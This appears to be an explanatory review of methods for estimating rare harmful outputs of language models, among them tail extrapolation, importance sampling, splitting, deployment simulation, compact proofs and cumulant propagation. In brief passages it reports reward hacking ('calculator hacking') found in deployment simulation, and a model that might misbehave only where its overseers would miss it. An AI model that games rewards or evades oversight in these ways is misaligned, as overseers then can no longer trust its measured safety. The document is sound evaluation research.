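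Jones and colleagues tested the method on 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, with 100,000 machine-written prompts for each. For each prompt, they measured the probability that a model would produce one fixed sentence of instructions, which takes a single pass through the model to compute. They used 100 to 1,000 test prompts to forecast the highest probability among 10,000 to 90,000 prompts. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time, but the average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, a factor of about 50. If both figures cover the same forecasts, the other 28% missed by at least 3.5 orders of magnitude on average. A simpler method, which fits a log-normal curve to all the scores, had an average error of 2.4 orders of magnitude.

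Forecasts of the share of prompts above a cutoff were better, with an average error of about 0.8 orders of magnitude, compared with 3.3 to 4.0 for the log-normal curve. However, too few test prompts crossed the cutoff to measure the share directly.

A fixed sentence captures only some harmful answers, since a model can give the same instructions in many other words. In a smaller experiment, Jones and colleagues therefore sampled at least 100 answers to each of 10,000 prompts from Claude 3.5 Haiku and checked them for a keyword that indicated harm. Their forecasts of the worst prompt's probability of producing the keyword were off by 0.17 on average. They correctly predicted whether that probability would exceed 0.5 in 75% of cases.

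None of these experiments extrapolated by more than three orders of magnitude, and all drew the test and deployment prompts from the same source. Jones and colleagues expect the line to continue beyond that range, since a larger deployment requires only a little more extrapolation on a logarithmic scale. They did not test this, because it would take millions to billions of prompts. In the running case, going from 1,000 test prompts to a billion requests means extrapolating by six orders of magnitude. To stay within the tested range, the developer would have to score a million prompts.

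### When the test lacks a kind of prompt

Suppose, in the example above, that one prompt in 50,000 is written in a rare code, and that the model answers such prompts harmfully half the time. A test of 999 prompts has a 98% chance of containing none of them. If it contains none, the ten highest scores, the line and the forecast do not change. But a deployment of 100,000 prompts has an 86% chance of containing at least one. If it does, its worst prompt has p(x) = 0.5, about 24 times the forecast of 2.1%. A billion requests would include about 20,000 coded prompts, and the model would answer about 10,000 of them harmfully.

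Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, derive a formula for the forecast error that isolates this problem. The forecast score minus the actual highest score is approximately

T + C − G.

T is sampling noise, and its distribution is the same for every model apart from a scale factor. With ten scores and the usual survival estimates, it tends to make the forecast too high. C comes from curvature. It makes the forecast too high if the model's top scores rise more slowly than a straight line, and too low if they rise faster. G is the effect of a rare, risky kind of input that appears in deployment but not in the test. It is never negative, so it can only make the forecast too low. For some distributions, such as those with very heavy tails, the formula leaves out a remainder about as large as the noise.

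Schwarzer and Niekum then tried the forecast on real user prompts that the WildChat dataset marks as toxic. The risk score measured the probability that a model's answer would begin with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all eleven models, which ranged from 270 million to 32 billion parameters. In one of the worse cases, it was too low by a factor of about 60 (1.8 orders of magnitude) when extrapolating from 250 prompts to only 2,050. Jones and colleagues had found underestimates in just 34% of their forecasts of the worst prompt. A developer therefore can't assume that the method will overestimate the risk, because the direction of the error depends on the prompts and the behaviour.

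If common prompts carry little information about rare ones, a better forecaster would not solve the problem. Schwarzer and Niekum fine-tune the model so that the same straight line predicts its failures. At each training step, they randomly split a large set of inputs into a small test set and a large simulated deployment, forecast the deployment's highest scores, and adjust the model's weights to reduce the forecast's squared error.

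A model can also become more predictable by becoming more dangerous. In one run on a model told to keep a password secret, the squared error fell from 2.9 to 0.33, but the highest probability of a leak rose from about 0.11 to over 0.5. The main version of the method therefore follows a score's gradient only when that would lower the score. With this restriction, the squared error in the password task fell by a factor of about 60, compared with less than 6 for training that simply lowered the risk scores. In a second task, where an agent crosses a grid with traps, the error fell by a factor of 14, compared with 15 for ordinary training for higher reward. The new method did better there only after both received a further correction fitted on the training tasks, which raised its factor to 52 and that of ordinary training to 26.

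Schwarzer and Niekum designed both tasks so that the original forecast would usually fail. On the toxic prompts, first attempts with the main version of the training made the model's replies collapse. A gentler version cut the forecast's squared error by a factor of 3.2 and improved the forecast for 33 of 40 test sets. The training needs deployment-sized sets of inputs, so it can't prepare a model for a kind of prompt that nobody has collected.

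### Importance sampling

Extrapolation depends on the shape of a tail that nobody has observed. Importance sampling avoids this by making failures common enough to observe. The tester samples answers y₁, …, y_k to a prompt from an altered model that misbehaves more often, then weights each one by how much likelier or less likely it is under the original model:

estimate of p(x) = (1/k) × Σ [P(yᵢ)/Q(yᵢ)] × h(yᵢ).

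Here P(yᵢ) is the original model's probability of giving answer yᵢ, Q(yᵢ) is the altered model's, and h(yᵢ) is 1 if the answer is harmful and 0 if not. The estimate is unbiased, meaning correct on average, as long as the altered model can produce every answer the original can.

Suppose the original model gives one particular harmful answer with probability 10⁻⁴ and the altered model gives it with probability 0.5. Each such answer from the altered model counts as 10⁻⁴/0.5 = 0.0002 instead of 1. If 52 of 100 answers sampled from the altered model are harmful, the estimate is 52 × 0.0002/100 = 1.04 × 10⁻⁴. The standard error is about 10% of the estimate. Reaching the same precision by sampling the original model would take about a million answers.

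An unbiased estimate can still be too low in nearly every run. Suppose the 10⁻⁴ is split between two harmful answers. The original model gives the first with probability 6 × 10⁻⁵ and the second with probability 4 × 10⁻⁵, while the altered model gives the first half the time and the second once in 100,000 times. About 999 out of 1,000 runs of 100 samples never produce the second answer and give an estimate near 6 × 10⁻⁵. In the remaining run, the second answer appears with a weight of 4 and raises the estimate to about 0.04. The average over many runs is the correct 10⁻⁴, but a tester who makes only one run will almost certainly underestimate the risk.

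The altered model should therefore fail in the same ways as the original, but more often. Angell and colleagues build it by activation steering, which adds a vector that moves the model's activations from those typical of safe examples towards those typical of unsafe ones. To keep the weights from varying too much, they also blend the steered model with the original and can switch back to the original partway through an answer. They choose the settings by searching on a tenth of the requests.

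With 1,000 samples per request, most of the method's estimates agreed with direct sampling of 10,000 answers. The paper reports matching direct sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer samples, and estimating probabilities of around 10⁻⁴ from 500 samples. But the comparison left out requests whose 10,000 direct answers contained no harm. A request with p(x) = 10⁻⁴ has a 37% chance of being left out, so the comparison is a poor test of the method at much smaller probabilities. The method also requires access to the model's weights.

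The wording of a request affects p(x) far more than these errors do. Angell and colleagues had another model, Grok-3, reword each request 25 times without trying to make it more effective. For one request, the estimate for the model Phi-4 rose from 5.0 × 10⁻¹² to 1.5 × 10⁻³ with the most harmful rewording. A measurement of one wording is therefore a poor guide to how a model handles the same question when other users word it differently.

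They also used the estimates for 30% of the rewordings to predict the worst of the remaining 70%, and the predictions were close. This test was easier than a real deployment because the 30% included a version of almost every request. Each request had 25 rewordings, so a random split would leave only about one request in 7,500 with none in the 30%.

### Wu and Hilton's benchmark

In 2025, Wu and Hilton compared estimators of a different quantity, the share of random inputs that make a small transformer choose one particular next token. The token is a harmless stand-in for a dangerous output. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) describes the benchmark and uses it to test the paper's own method. The benchmark covers eight input distributions and transformers with one, two and four layers. Wu and Hilton obtained reference probabilities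 by running about 4.3 billion random inputs from each distribution. Parulekar and Liu tested tokens with probabilities between 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁵. A token with probability 10⁻⁹ appears only about four times in 4.3 billion inputs, so its reference value has a standard error of nearly 50%.

Two of Wu and Hilton's methods use importance sampling. They search for inputs that trigger the target token and reweight them. Another method, quadratic logit decomposition (QLD), works with the activations just before the model's output. It splits each activation vector into a component that favours the target token and a remainder, then pairs every component with every remainder. This turns 1,000 real activations into a million synthetic ones, and QLD counts how many of those lead to the target token. The estimate is valid only if the component and the remainder are statistically independent, which may not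 hold for real activations.

When Parulekar and Liu ran these methods, the importance samplers often found no input that triggered the rarest tokens and returned zero. QLD avoided zeros but overestimated the probabilities, most of all for the rarest tokens. Wu and Hilton had scored the methods with a loss that is undefined at zero, so they first adjusted each method's estimates with a formula fitted to the known probabilities. A developer could not make that adjustment without already knowing the probabilities the methods are meant to estimate.

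### Splitting a rare event into likelier steps

Direct sampling takes about 100 million inputs to find one failure that has probability 10⁻⁸. Splitting methods break the search into eight steps, each with probability 0.1. The tester draws 1,000 inputs and keeps the 100 with the highest risk scores. The lowest score among these becomes a threshold that about one random input in ten passes. The tester then copies the survivors until there are 1,000 again and changes each copy slightly at random, rejecting any change that takes it below the threshold. A further acceptance rule keeps the copies distributed like random inputs that pass the threshold. The top 100 of the new set define the next threshold, and the process repeats.

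After eight steps the estimated probability is 0.1⁸ = 10⁻⁸, from about 8,000 inputs. If the samples within each step were independent, the standard error would be about 27% of the estimate. Direct sampling would need 1.4 billion inputs to be that precise. The real error is larger because copies of the same survivor resemble one another. The method also needs a score that rises gradually towards failure. If a model misbehaves only after one exact password and near misses leave the score unchanged, the method has no intermediate steps to use.

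Small changes to a text are hard to make because swapping one word can alter its whole meaning, so Parulekar and Liu change activations instead. Their score is the target token's lead over the strongest alternative, and the event occurs when that lead reaches zero. They draw the activations from a heavy-tailed distribution fitted to real activations, so the result is only as reliable as the fit.

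On Wu and Hilton's benchmark, the splitting estimates centred more closely on the reference values than QLD's did, but the estimates for individual tokens were more scattered. With roughly equal penalties for overestimates and underestimates, splitting did better on the one-layer and four-layer models and nearly tied with QLD on the two-layer model. QLD did better when underestimates were penalised much more heavily, because it tends to overestimate. That bias could suit a developer who worries more about missing a failure than about a false alarm. The largest model tested had only four layers, so these results are weak evidence about how the methods would compare on commercial models.

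*Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) estimates the probability of a harmful answer to a single prompt by copying unfinished answers that look risky. Suppose there are 100 partial answers, each with weight 0.01, and only one looks risky. The method replaces them with 50 drawn from the harmless-looking group and 50 copies of the risky one. Each group keeps its total weight, so the harmless-looking answers now weigh 0.99/50 = 0.0198 each and the risky ones 0.01/50 = 0.0002. The original model then continues all 100, and the method regroups them along the way. The estimate is the total weight of the finished answers that are harmful. The tester's choice of groups affects the estimate's precision but does not bias it.

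Liu and colleagues compared their estimates with 1,048,576 direct samples from a story-writing model with 33 million parameters. For one opening line, 13 of the direct samples were toxic, a probability of 1.24 × 10⁻⁵. The best grouping, which used the model's activations early on and a toxicity score later, halved the number of samples needed. Grouping by the toxicity score alone was less efficient than direct sampling. The best method's average over 40 runs differed from the direct-sampling figure by 4.2%. This is weak evidence of accuracy, because a figure based on only 13 toxic stories has a standard error of about 28%. The estimates also varied between runs by more than their average value.

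Their experiments on Llama-3.1-8B used 10,000 direct samples as the reference and covered harms that were not very rare, with probabilities from 0.25% to 3.8%. The average estimates were off by 14% to 26%, compared with 31% to 129% for Angell and colleagues' method with the same number of samples.

Weighted partial answers can also give more accurate estimates when a developer changes the scoring rule after sampling. In one story-writing test, Liu and colleagues lowered the toxicity threshold and reused the samples they already had. The estimates from weighted partial answers stayed within about 14% of the direct count. Estimates from the steered model were off by as much as 58%, because that model had concentrated on answers that met the old threshold.

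Both methods need access to the model's internals. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that needs only prompts and answers. The researchers generate a list of random numbers and use the vocabulary of a small second model to turn it into a 40-token prompt. Changing the numbers slightly gives a new prompt, which makes splitting possible. They looked for answers that waste computing power by running to at least 20,000 tokens or repeating themselves endlessly.

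For Claude Sonnet 4.6 at high reasoning effort, the successive length thresholds were 878, 1,719 and 8,118 tokens, and a tenth of the samples at each stage exceeded the threshold. About a third of the last set reached 20,000 tokens, so the estimated probability of reaching that length was 0.1³ × 0.335 = 3.35 × 10⁻⁴, or 0.0335%, from 3,700 requests. For GPT-5.4 at its highest tested effort, the estimate was 1.3%.

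Eshra and colleagues checked the method against direct sampling in four configurations. In each, the average of five runs fell within the 95% interval from direct sampling. They don't claim the method is accurate for much smaller probabilities. They warn that the results do not estimate how often users will meet these faults, because users don't send random strings of tokens. Replacing the second model, which also changed the mix of prompts, changed some estimates by up to two orders of magnitude.

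### Replaying real conversations

A developer with an earlier model in use can take more realistic prompts from that model's conversations. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) start with conversations that users had with a previous model and remove identifying details. They keep the beginning of each conversation, have the new model write the next response, and measure how often undesired behaviour appears. OpenAI, which presents the method in *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), now uses it alongside targeted tests and red-teaming. After release, the company can make the same measurement on real traffic and compare it with the forecast.

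A forum copy of OpenAI's *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* reports that, for GPT-5.4, the simulation predicted the direction of change 92% of the time among categories of behaviour whose rate changed by at least a factor of 1.5. *The Core Methodology*, a third-party summary, reports that the predicted rates had a median error of a factor of 1.5. With an error of that size, a forecast of one in 10,000 would mean a true rate of about one in 15,000 or one in 6,700. The summary also says the simulation revealed "calculator hacking", a form of reward hacking (scoring well through an unintended shortcut) that narrower tests had missed. For models that use tools such as browsers, a second language model imitates the tools' responses, so the forecast also depends on how realistic the imitation is.

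These errors are much smaller than those of the tail forecasts, but the method measures failures that are more common. According to a reposted article, *OpenAI’s Deployment Simulation Extends Pre-Deployment Risk Assessment to Agentic Coding* (2026), the method cannot measure behaviour that occurs less than once in 200,000 messages. In the running case, a failure slightly rarer than that would still produce about 5,000 harmful answers.

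Replayed conversations could also supply the test prompts for extrapolation, as Jones and colleagues suggest building test sets from past usage. With a million conversations, a forecast for a billion requests would stay within the three orders of magnitude that Jones and colleagues tested. The forecast would still miss any risky kind of request that users start sending only once the new model is available.

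## Bounds and estimates computed from a model's weights

Testing shows how a model responds to the inputs tried. A developer with the weights can also calculate how the model behaves on average over a whole set of inputs, including those that nobody has run. The result can be a proved lower bound on the model's accuracy or an unproved estimate. So far, researchers have done this only for very small trained networks and somewhat larger untrained ones.

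### Turning an explanation into a proof

The simplest way to prove a model's accuracy is to run it on every possible input, but a language model has far too many possible inputs for this. In mechanistic interpretability, researchers try to work out which algorithm a network's weights carry out. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) asked whether this knowledge allows a shorter proof.

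Gross and colleagues trained a transformer with 8,320 weights to read four whole numbers from 0 to 63 and output the largest. There are 64⁴, or about 16.8 million, possible inputs, few enough to run them all and check any shorter proof against the results. The network has one attention layer, which gives each number in the input a share of attention and takes an average weighted by those shares. They studied one trained model and found that raising a number by 1 multiplies its attention, relative to the other numbers, by about 3.4, and that the layer copies to the output whichever number gets the most attention. If the input is 39, 39, 40, 39, the 40 gets about 53% of the attention, and if the other numbers are much smaller, it gets nearly all of the attention.

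Each proof consists of a program that takes a model's weights and returns a number, and a mathematical argument that, for any weights, this number is no higher than the model's true accuracy. Running the program on a model therefore gives a guaranteed lower bound on that model's accuracy. An explanation of how the model works helps a researcher design the program. If the explanation is wrong, the program returns a lower number, but the bound still holds. The length of the proof is roughly the number of arithmetic operations the program performs.

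One of the programs relies on attention being a weighted average. For example, if the model answers correctly on the inputs 5, 5, 40, 23 and 17, 17, 40, 23, it must also answer correctly on 5, 17, 40, 23, which lies between them. The program therefore checks only inputs with at most three different numbers: the largest, the last and one other. The number of cases then grows with the cube of the vocabulary size instead of its fourth power. The program counts an input as wrong if the model fails on any of the simpler inputs checked in its place, so the bound can be below the true accuracy.

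Programs that use less compute skip even these combinations. They split the model's calculation into parts and use the worst case for each part separately, which can give a very loose bound. Suppose a score is the sum of two parts, f and g, that both depend on a number y. If y = 1, f is 0 and g is 10 or 11. If y = 2, f is 10 and g is 0 or 1. The sum is never below 10, but adding the separate minimums gives 0, because f is lowest when y = 1 and g is lowest when y = 2. Gross and colleagues tighten the bound by moving the average of g for each y into f. The first part is then 10.5 for both values of y, the remainder of g is at least −0.5, and the minimums add up to 10.

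They wrote 102 programs and ran them on 151 models trained from different random seeds. The table shows four of the programs, with the computation each requires rounded to the nearest power of two.

| Program | Operations | Accuracy bound (mean ± standard deviation) |
|---|---:|---:|
| Run every input | 2⁴⁷ (about 1.4 × 10¹⁴) | 99.92% ± 0.15% |
| Check inputs with at most three different numbers | 2²⁵ (about 3.4 × 10⁷) | 95.31% ± 0.87% |
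| Treat parts separately, after moving averages | 2²¹ (about 2.1 × 10⁶) | 70.2% ± 3.3% |
| Treat parts separately, without moving averages | 2²¹ (about 2.1 × 10⁶) | 34.9% ± 8.0% |

The second program needs about four million times less computation than running the model on every input, and its bound is less than five percentage points lower. Its bound also varies little between seeds, although the explanation came from a single model. Reducing the computation by another factor of 16 lowers the bound by another 25 points, even with the averaging trick. Some of the other programs that need little computation returned bounds of about 0.0003%, which are true but too low to be useful.

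### Why small unexplained errors loosen the bound

An explanation never accounts for every weight exactly. The part it leaves out often looks like noise, and a proof has to assume that this noise combines in the most harmful way possible. If 100 independent errors of size 0.01 have random signs, their sum is typically about 0.1, but in the worst case it is 1.

In the Max-of-K models, a product of several matrices determines how much attention each number gets. One pattern in this product, that larger numbers get more attention, is about 620 times as strong as the next, so replacing the product with that pattern changes little. But multiplying out the matrices to confirm this takes a lot of compute, so Gross and colleagues simplified each matrix first and bounded its leftover error. When they assumed these errors combined in the worst possible way, the bound on the total error was orders of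 magnitude larger than the real error, and the accuracy bound became trivial. They suspect that many networks have no short explanation for why such errors don't build up, and therefore no short proof that they don't.

### How far compact proofs have scaled

Two studies from 2024 extended the method to networks with other kinds of layer. In *Modular addition without black-boxes*, Yip, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) studied a transformer that adds two numbers and gives the remainder after division by 59. Its attention is fixed, and most of the computation happens in a multilayer perceptron (MLP), a network or part of one that alternates matrix multiplications with a simple function such as max(0, x). They found that each of the 512 neurons computes the area of a thin rectangle under a curve, and the sum of these areas approximates an integral with a known answer. They could then bound the layer's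 error from the widths of the rectangles, without testing all 3,481 pairs of numbers.

Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, trained networks to combine permutations of five objects. Two earlier research teams had given conflicting explanations of how such networks work, and neither explanation led to a useful bound. Wu, Jaburi and colleagues used a new explanation to write a program that bounds a network's accuracy three times faster than running the network on every input. The program proved that 45% of the networks were at least 95% accurate.

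In all of this work, a person had to write the proof for one kind of model and one task. In *Evaluating Explanations*, a review of ways to judge explanations, Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) call compact proofs promising but note that nobody knows how to apply them to much larger models and still get informative bounds.

*Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) describes a way to automate the proofs. A crosscoder is a second network that learns to describe the activations in many layers of a model as a combination of features from one shared list. The proof replaces each layer's activations with this description and bounds the resulting error from layer to layer:

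error after a layer ≤ K × (error before it) + (new error in this layer),

where K is the layer's Lipschitz constant. If K is 2 and every layer adds 0.01, the bound is about 10 after ten layers and over 10,000 after twenty.

The researchers worked mainly with a story-writing model that has 33 million parameters. They got informative bounds within single MLP layers but none for the whole model. Part of the error comes from several features acting on the same neuron. On average, a neuron's strongest feature accounted for 30% of the total. Training the crosscoder with a penalty on the other features raised this to 60%, with almost no loss of accuracy in describing the activations. They found similar trade-offs in a story-writing model with 124 million parameters and in the Pythia family of language models. Increasing the strongest feature's share should tighten future bounds, but errors would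 still multiply between layers.

Other recent work proves narrower statements. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) starts from an observation about one input, such as which words get the most attention, and proves that it holds for every input within a small distance of that one. Such a proof doesn't bound the model's accuracy over all inputs.

Gross and colleagues suggest that researchers might overcome the compounding errors by estimating how the errors typically combine, instead of proving a bound on the worst case. The Alignment Research Center, which funded their project, is developing such estimates.

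### Presuming independence

Suppose a model gives a harmful answer only if a request asks about a certain toxin and is written in a certain rare language. Each condition holds for one request in 10,000. If the conditions are independent, both hold with probability 10⁻⁴ × 10⁻⁴ = 10⁻⁸, or for one request in 100 million. A tester would need around 100 million random requests to see one harmful answer, but only tens of thousands to estimate how common each condition is.

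Alignment Research Center's *Competing with sampling*, published in 2025, gives a similar example with three independent conditions, each with probability 10⁻⁶. Direct sampling would take about 10¹⁸ trials to find a case where all three hold, while measuring the conditions separately would take about three million trials in total.

The presumption of independence is the practice of treating quantities as independent until there is a known reason to think otherwise. The exact formula has another term:

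P(A and B) = P(A) × P(B) + Cov(A, B).

The covariance, Cov(A, B), is zero if the conditions are independent and positive if they tend to occur together. Here it is almost exactly 10⁻⁴ times their correlation.

| Correlation | Probability of both | Expected harmful answers in a billion requests |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 0 | 10⁻⁸ | 10 |
| 0.001 | 1.1 × 10⁻⁷ | 110 |
| 0.1 | 10⁻⁵ | 10,000 |
| 1 | 10⁻⁴ | 100,000 |

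A correlation of 0.1 means that about one in ten requests about the toxin is in the rare language. A correlation that small would be easy to overlook, yet it makes the estimate a thousand times too low. An attacker who knows about both conditions would combine them on purpose.

### Passing means, variances and higher cumulants through layers

The Center wants estimators that can take such correlations into account when someone finds them in the weights. It calls an estimator mechanistic if it doesn't rely on the assumption that untested inputs resemble tested ones. Suppose a function has 1,024 possible inputs, and all we know about its structure is a rough argument that its average output is 0. Someone runs 100 inputs and gets 1 each time. A sampling estimator gives an average of 1. A mechanistic estimator gives 100/1,024, or about 0.1, because the 100 results don't change the estimate of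 0 for the other 924 inputs. To reach 1 without running those inputs, it would need an explanation of why the output is always 1. The Center says it has no formal definition of "mechanistic".

Its main method for neural networks is cumulant propagation, which Paul Christiano, Eric Neyman and Mark Xu introduced in 2022. Cumulants are numbers that describe a probability distribution. The first is the mean and the second is the variance, or the covariance for two variables. The third measures how lopsided a distribution is, and the fourth how heavy its tails are. For a normal distribution, every cumulant after the second is zero.

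As an example of the method, suppose the toy network from the introduction has independent normal inputs x₁ and x₂, each with mean 0 and variance 1.

1. The sums x₁ + x₂ and x₁ − x₂ each have mean 0 and variance 2. Their covariance is 0.
2. The function max(0, x) turns these into z₁ and z₂. A standard formula gives each a mean of 0.564 and a variance of 0.682.
3. The neuron z₄ receives −z₁ + 2z₂. Its mean is −0.564 + 2 × 0.564 = 0.564, and its variance is (1 + 4) × 0.682 = 3.41.
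4. If this input were normal, the mean of z₄ = max(0, −z₁ + 2z₂) would be 1.053.

The estimate is 15% higher than the true mean of 0.913 because z₁ and z₂ can't be negative, which makes the input to z₄ lopsided. Correcting for the third cumulant lowers the estimate to 1.016, and also correcting for the fourth lowers it to 0.973, still without running the network on any input.

Real layers have many neurons that depend on one another, so the method also has to track how they vary together. A layer with 256 neurons has 65,536 second-order cumulants and about 16.8 million third-order ones, if every ordering counts separately. Each further order requires much more computation.

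### The matching sampling principle

The average of N random samples has an expected squared error equal to the variance of the output divided by N. The matching sampling principle is the Center's conjecture that for every architecture there is a mechanistic estimator that does at least as well in roughly the time needed to run the model on N inputs. The estimator takes the model's weights and an explanation of their structure. The explanation can be up to about as long as the list of weights, and people don't need to understand it.

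In that simple form, the explanation could just contain the answer. The Center therefore adds a second input, a randomly chosen context, and requires the estimator to be accurate on average over contexts, because a short explanation can't list the answers for all of them.

The argument for the principle is that unexpected behaviour must have a cause. Suppose a circuit with 100 input bits outputs 1 on 49% of inputs, but a rough calculation gives 50%. About 10,000 samples would reveal the difference. If it arises because different parts of the circuit reuse the same inputs, an explanation can describe the resulting correlation. If it arises because only ten of the bits matter, an explanation can identify them, and the estimator can check all 1,024 combinations of their values. These examples make the principle plausible but don't prove it, since the cause might be hard to find or to describe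 briefly. Another version of the principle therefore requires a procedure that finds the explanation during training, using about as much compute as the training itself.

The Alignment Research Center hopes that an estimator that matches sampling on every network would do far better than sampling on highly structured networks, such as trained ones. Its paper *Mechanistic estimation for expectations of random products* reports methods competitive with sampling for several random mathematical problems, including estimating the number of solutions to a random logical formula.

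### Results for random multilayer perceptrons

According to a summary of the talk *Low probability estimation*, the Center's researchers turned to simpler, randomly initialised networks after experiments like those on Wu and Hilton's benchmark. Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026) report the main result in *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*. They draw an MLP's weights at random, as a developer does before training, and estimate its average output over normally distributed inputs.

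For a network of width n (n neurons per layer), sampling reaches a mean squared error of about ε² in time proportional to n²/ε². A form of cumulant propagation provably reaches the same error in time proportional to n/ε², which is n times faster apart from constant factors. The proof covers networks of fixed depth with polynomial activation functions, and requires ε² to shrink at least as fast as 1/n² as the width grows. The error is averaged over random weights, so the proof doesn't bound the error for any particular network.

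They then tested networks of width 256 that use max(0, x), comparing the estimates with the average of about 17 billion samples. With two hidden layers, their best methods were around 1,000 times more efficient than sampling, measured in arithmetic operations. With four hidden layers, the advantage was about 10 to 100 times. With eight, the methods did worse than sampling once they included fourth-order cumulants. The advantage therefore shrinks with depth, although the theory predicts that wider networks would restore it.

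A simpler version of the algorithm, which gave no special treatment to terms in which the same neuron appears more than once, had an error that didn't shrink as the networks got wider.

The method's advantage over sampling grew as events became rarer. Wu and colleagues changed the last layer so that its average output was the probability of a neuron's input exceeding 3. Their method used about as much computation as running 5,695 samples, and that many samples can't measure probabilities much below 1/5,695, or 1.8 × 10⁻⁴. For probabilities 100 times lower than that, the method's relative error was under 30%, and it beat every alternative they tried until the probabilities were nearly 10,000 times lower. *Probabilistic Methods*, a research agenda from the UK's AI Security Institute, treats estimating the probabilities of such rare events as an open problem. These estimates matter because a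 model trying to evade oversight might misbehave only in the rare cases where its overseers would miss it.

These comparisons count operations rather than running time. Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* notes that the method often takes longer to run than sampling, because the researchers have not seriously tried to optimise the code.

### What is still missing

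The largest gap is in handling the structure that a network learns during training. In a wide random network, activations are close to normally distributed, so a few low-order cumulants describe them well. Training can make particular higher-order cumulants important, and the Alignment Research Center says its algorithm would need some form of advice about which ones to track. The problem appears even in networks with one hidden layer. If someone chooses the final weights freely, the low-order cumulants may no longer be the largest, and the Center doesn't expect cumulant propagation to work in that case.

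*A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* gives one researcher's personal view of work at the Alignment Research Center (ARC). He writes that the group doesn't yet fully understand a single non-trivial example of turning learned structure into advice, and that continued failure to find good examples would be a serious warning sign.

Another gap is that the requests people send to a chatbot, unlike a normal distribution, have no formula. He suggests learning the distribution of requests from samples and then analysing the model mechanistically. He reasons that training may have shaped the model to look safe, while nothing has shaped the data that way. This seems reasonable for ordinary users, but not for attackers, who choose requests because they cause failures. He says the Center has spent very little time on this problem.

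The structure in a model's weights may also be hidden. Most cryptographers believe that a program can be scrambled so that no efficient analysis of its code reveals more than its inputs and outputs do. If someone could scramble a network's weights this way, then in the worst case, studying the finished weights would reveal no more than running the network. The Center therefore plans to watch the training process and record structure as it forms. A developer who only has weights from someone else can't do this.

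### What each guarantee covers

A compact proof covers every input in its domain, provided it also allows for the rounding errors described in the introduction. A poor explanation produces a low bound, so a weak proof is easy to recognize. In the running case, a developer who wants to show that at most one answer in a million is harmful would need a bound of 99.9999%. The best bound in Gross and colleagues' table that doesn't require running every input is 95.31%, which would allow about 47 million harmful answers in a billion requests. The developer would also need a formal definition of harm and a suitable description of the requests.

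A mechanistic estimate, by contrast, can be wrong without any sign of it. In the toxin example, the calculation gives 10⁻⁸ whether the real probability is 10⁻⁸ or 10⁻⁵. Checking the estimator against sampling on common events is useful, but it may not reveal a correlation that matters only for rare ones. A low estimate would therefore be weak grounds for releasing a trained language model. A high estimate could be useful sooner, because it would give testers a reason to search for the failure.

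## Scores for how well an explanation matches a model

Nobody can yet write an informative compact proof for a large language model, so most researchers test their explanations with an easier check, a faithfulness score. They alter everything in the model outside the explanation and measure how closely the output still matches the original.

### Circuits and sparse autoencoders

A circuit is a subset of a model's parts that researchers hypothesise produces one behaviour. Researchers draw the model as a graph. The nodes are usually attention heads, which move information between words, and MLP layers. An edge joins two nodes if one takes the other's output as input. A circuit is a selection of edges that leads from the input to the output. The most studied example is in GPT-2 small, an early language model, and performs indirect object identification (IOI). Given "When John and Mary went to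 the store, John bought flowers for", the model should continue with "Mary".

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small network that rewrites a model's activations as a few active features. It turns a vector of activations x into a list of features f, and then turns the features back into an approximation x̂:

f = max(0, Wx + b), x̂ = Vf + c.

Training adjusts W, V, b and c so that x̂ is close to x and most features are zero. A layer with 2,000 activations might be represented by 16,000 features, with about 50 nonzero on any one word. Researchers hope that each feature matches one recognisable concept, such as chemistry or French, whereas single neurons often respond to several unrelated ones.

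### Loss recovered and divergence

To score an SAE, a researcher replaces a layer's activations with the SAE's reconstruction, x̂, and runs the rest of the model. A language model's loss is the average of −ln P, where P is the probability the model gave to the actual next token. The score compares three losses: the normal loss, the loss with the SAE in place, and the loss with the layer ablated, for example by setting its activations to zero.

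loss recovered = (L_ablated − L_SAE) / (L_ablated − L_normal)

Suppose these losses are 12.0 when ablated, 2.5 with the SAE and 2.0 normally. The SAE recovers 9.5/10 = 95% of the loss, but the remaining 0.5 is large. It lowers the probability of the correct token by a typical factor of e^0.5, or about 1.65, at each step, and the probability of a 100-token passage by a factor of about 5 × 10²¹.

The percentage also depends on how much the ablation raises the loss. The same SAE would recover 90% if the ablated loss were 7.0 and 97.5% if it were 22.0. The extra loss would be 0.5 in both cases, so it is worth publishing alongside the percentage.

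Loss ignores how a model divides the remaining probability among the other tokens. Suppose a model gives tokens A, B and C probabilities of 50%, 40% and 10%, and with the SAE they become 50%, 10% and 40%. If the next token in the text is A, the loss is the same and the SAE recovers 100% of it. But if B begins a refusal and C begins a harmful answer, the altered model is much more dangerous. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence compares the whole distributions, P from the original model and Q from the altered one:

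D(P‖Q) = Σ P(y) ln[P(y)/Q(y)].

It is zero if the two are identical and 0.42 in this example.

### Ablation and causal scrubbing

For a circuit, researchers ablate everything outside it. On the IOI task, the procedure has four steps.

1. Run the model on the original prompt and record the lead of "Mary" over "John" in logits, the raw scores that the model converts into probabilities.
2. Run it on a corrupted prompt with the same structure but three different names, and store the activations.
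3. Run the original prompt again, replacing every activation outside the circuit with the stored one.
4. Divide the new lead by the original lead.

If the logit for "Mary" exceeds the logit for "John" by 4 in the full model and by 3 in the circuit, the circuit recovers 75% of the logit difference. A score above 100% means the circuit gives "Mary" a larger lead than the full model does, and a score below zero means the circuit gives "John" the higher logit.

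Researchers can take the replacement values from another prompt, as in step 3, which is called resampling. They also use zeros, random noise or the average over many prompts. Zeros delete everything a part contributes, while averages and resampled values preserve whatever is the same across the prompts, such as the fact that the next word should be a name.

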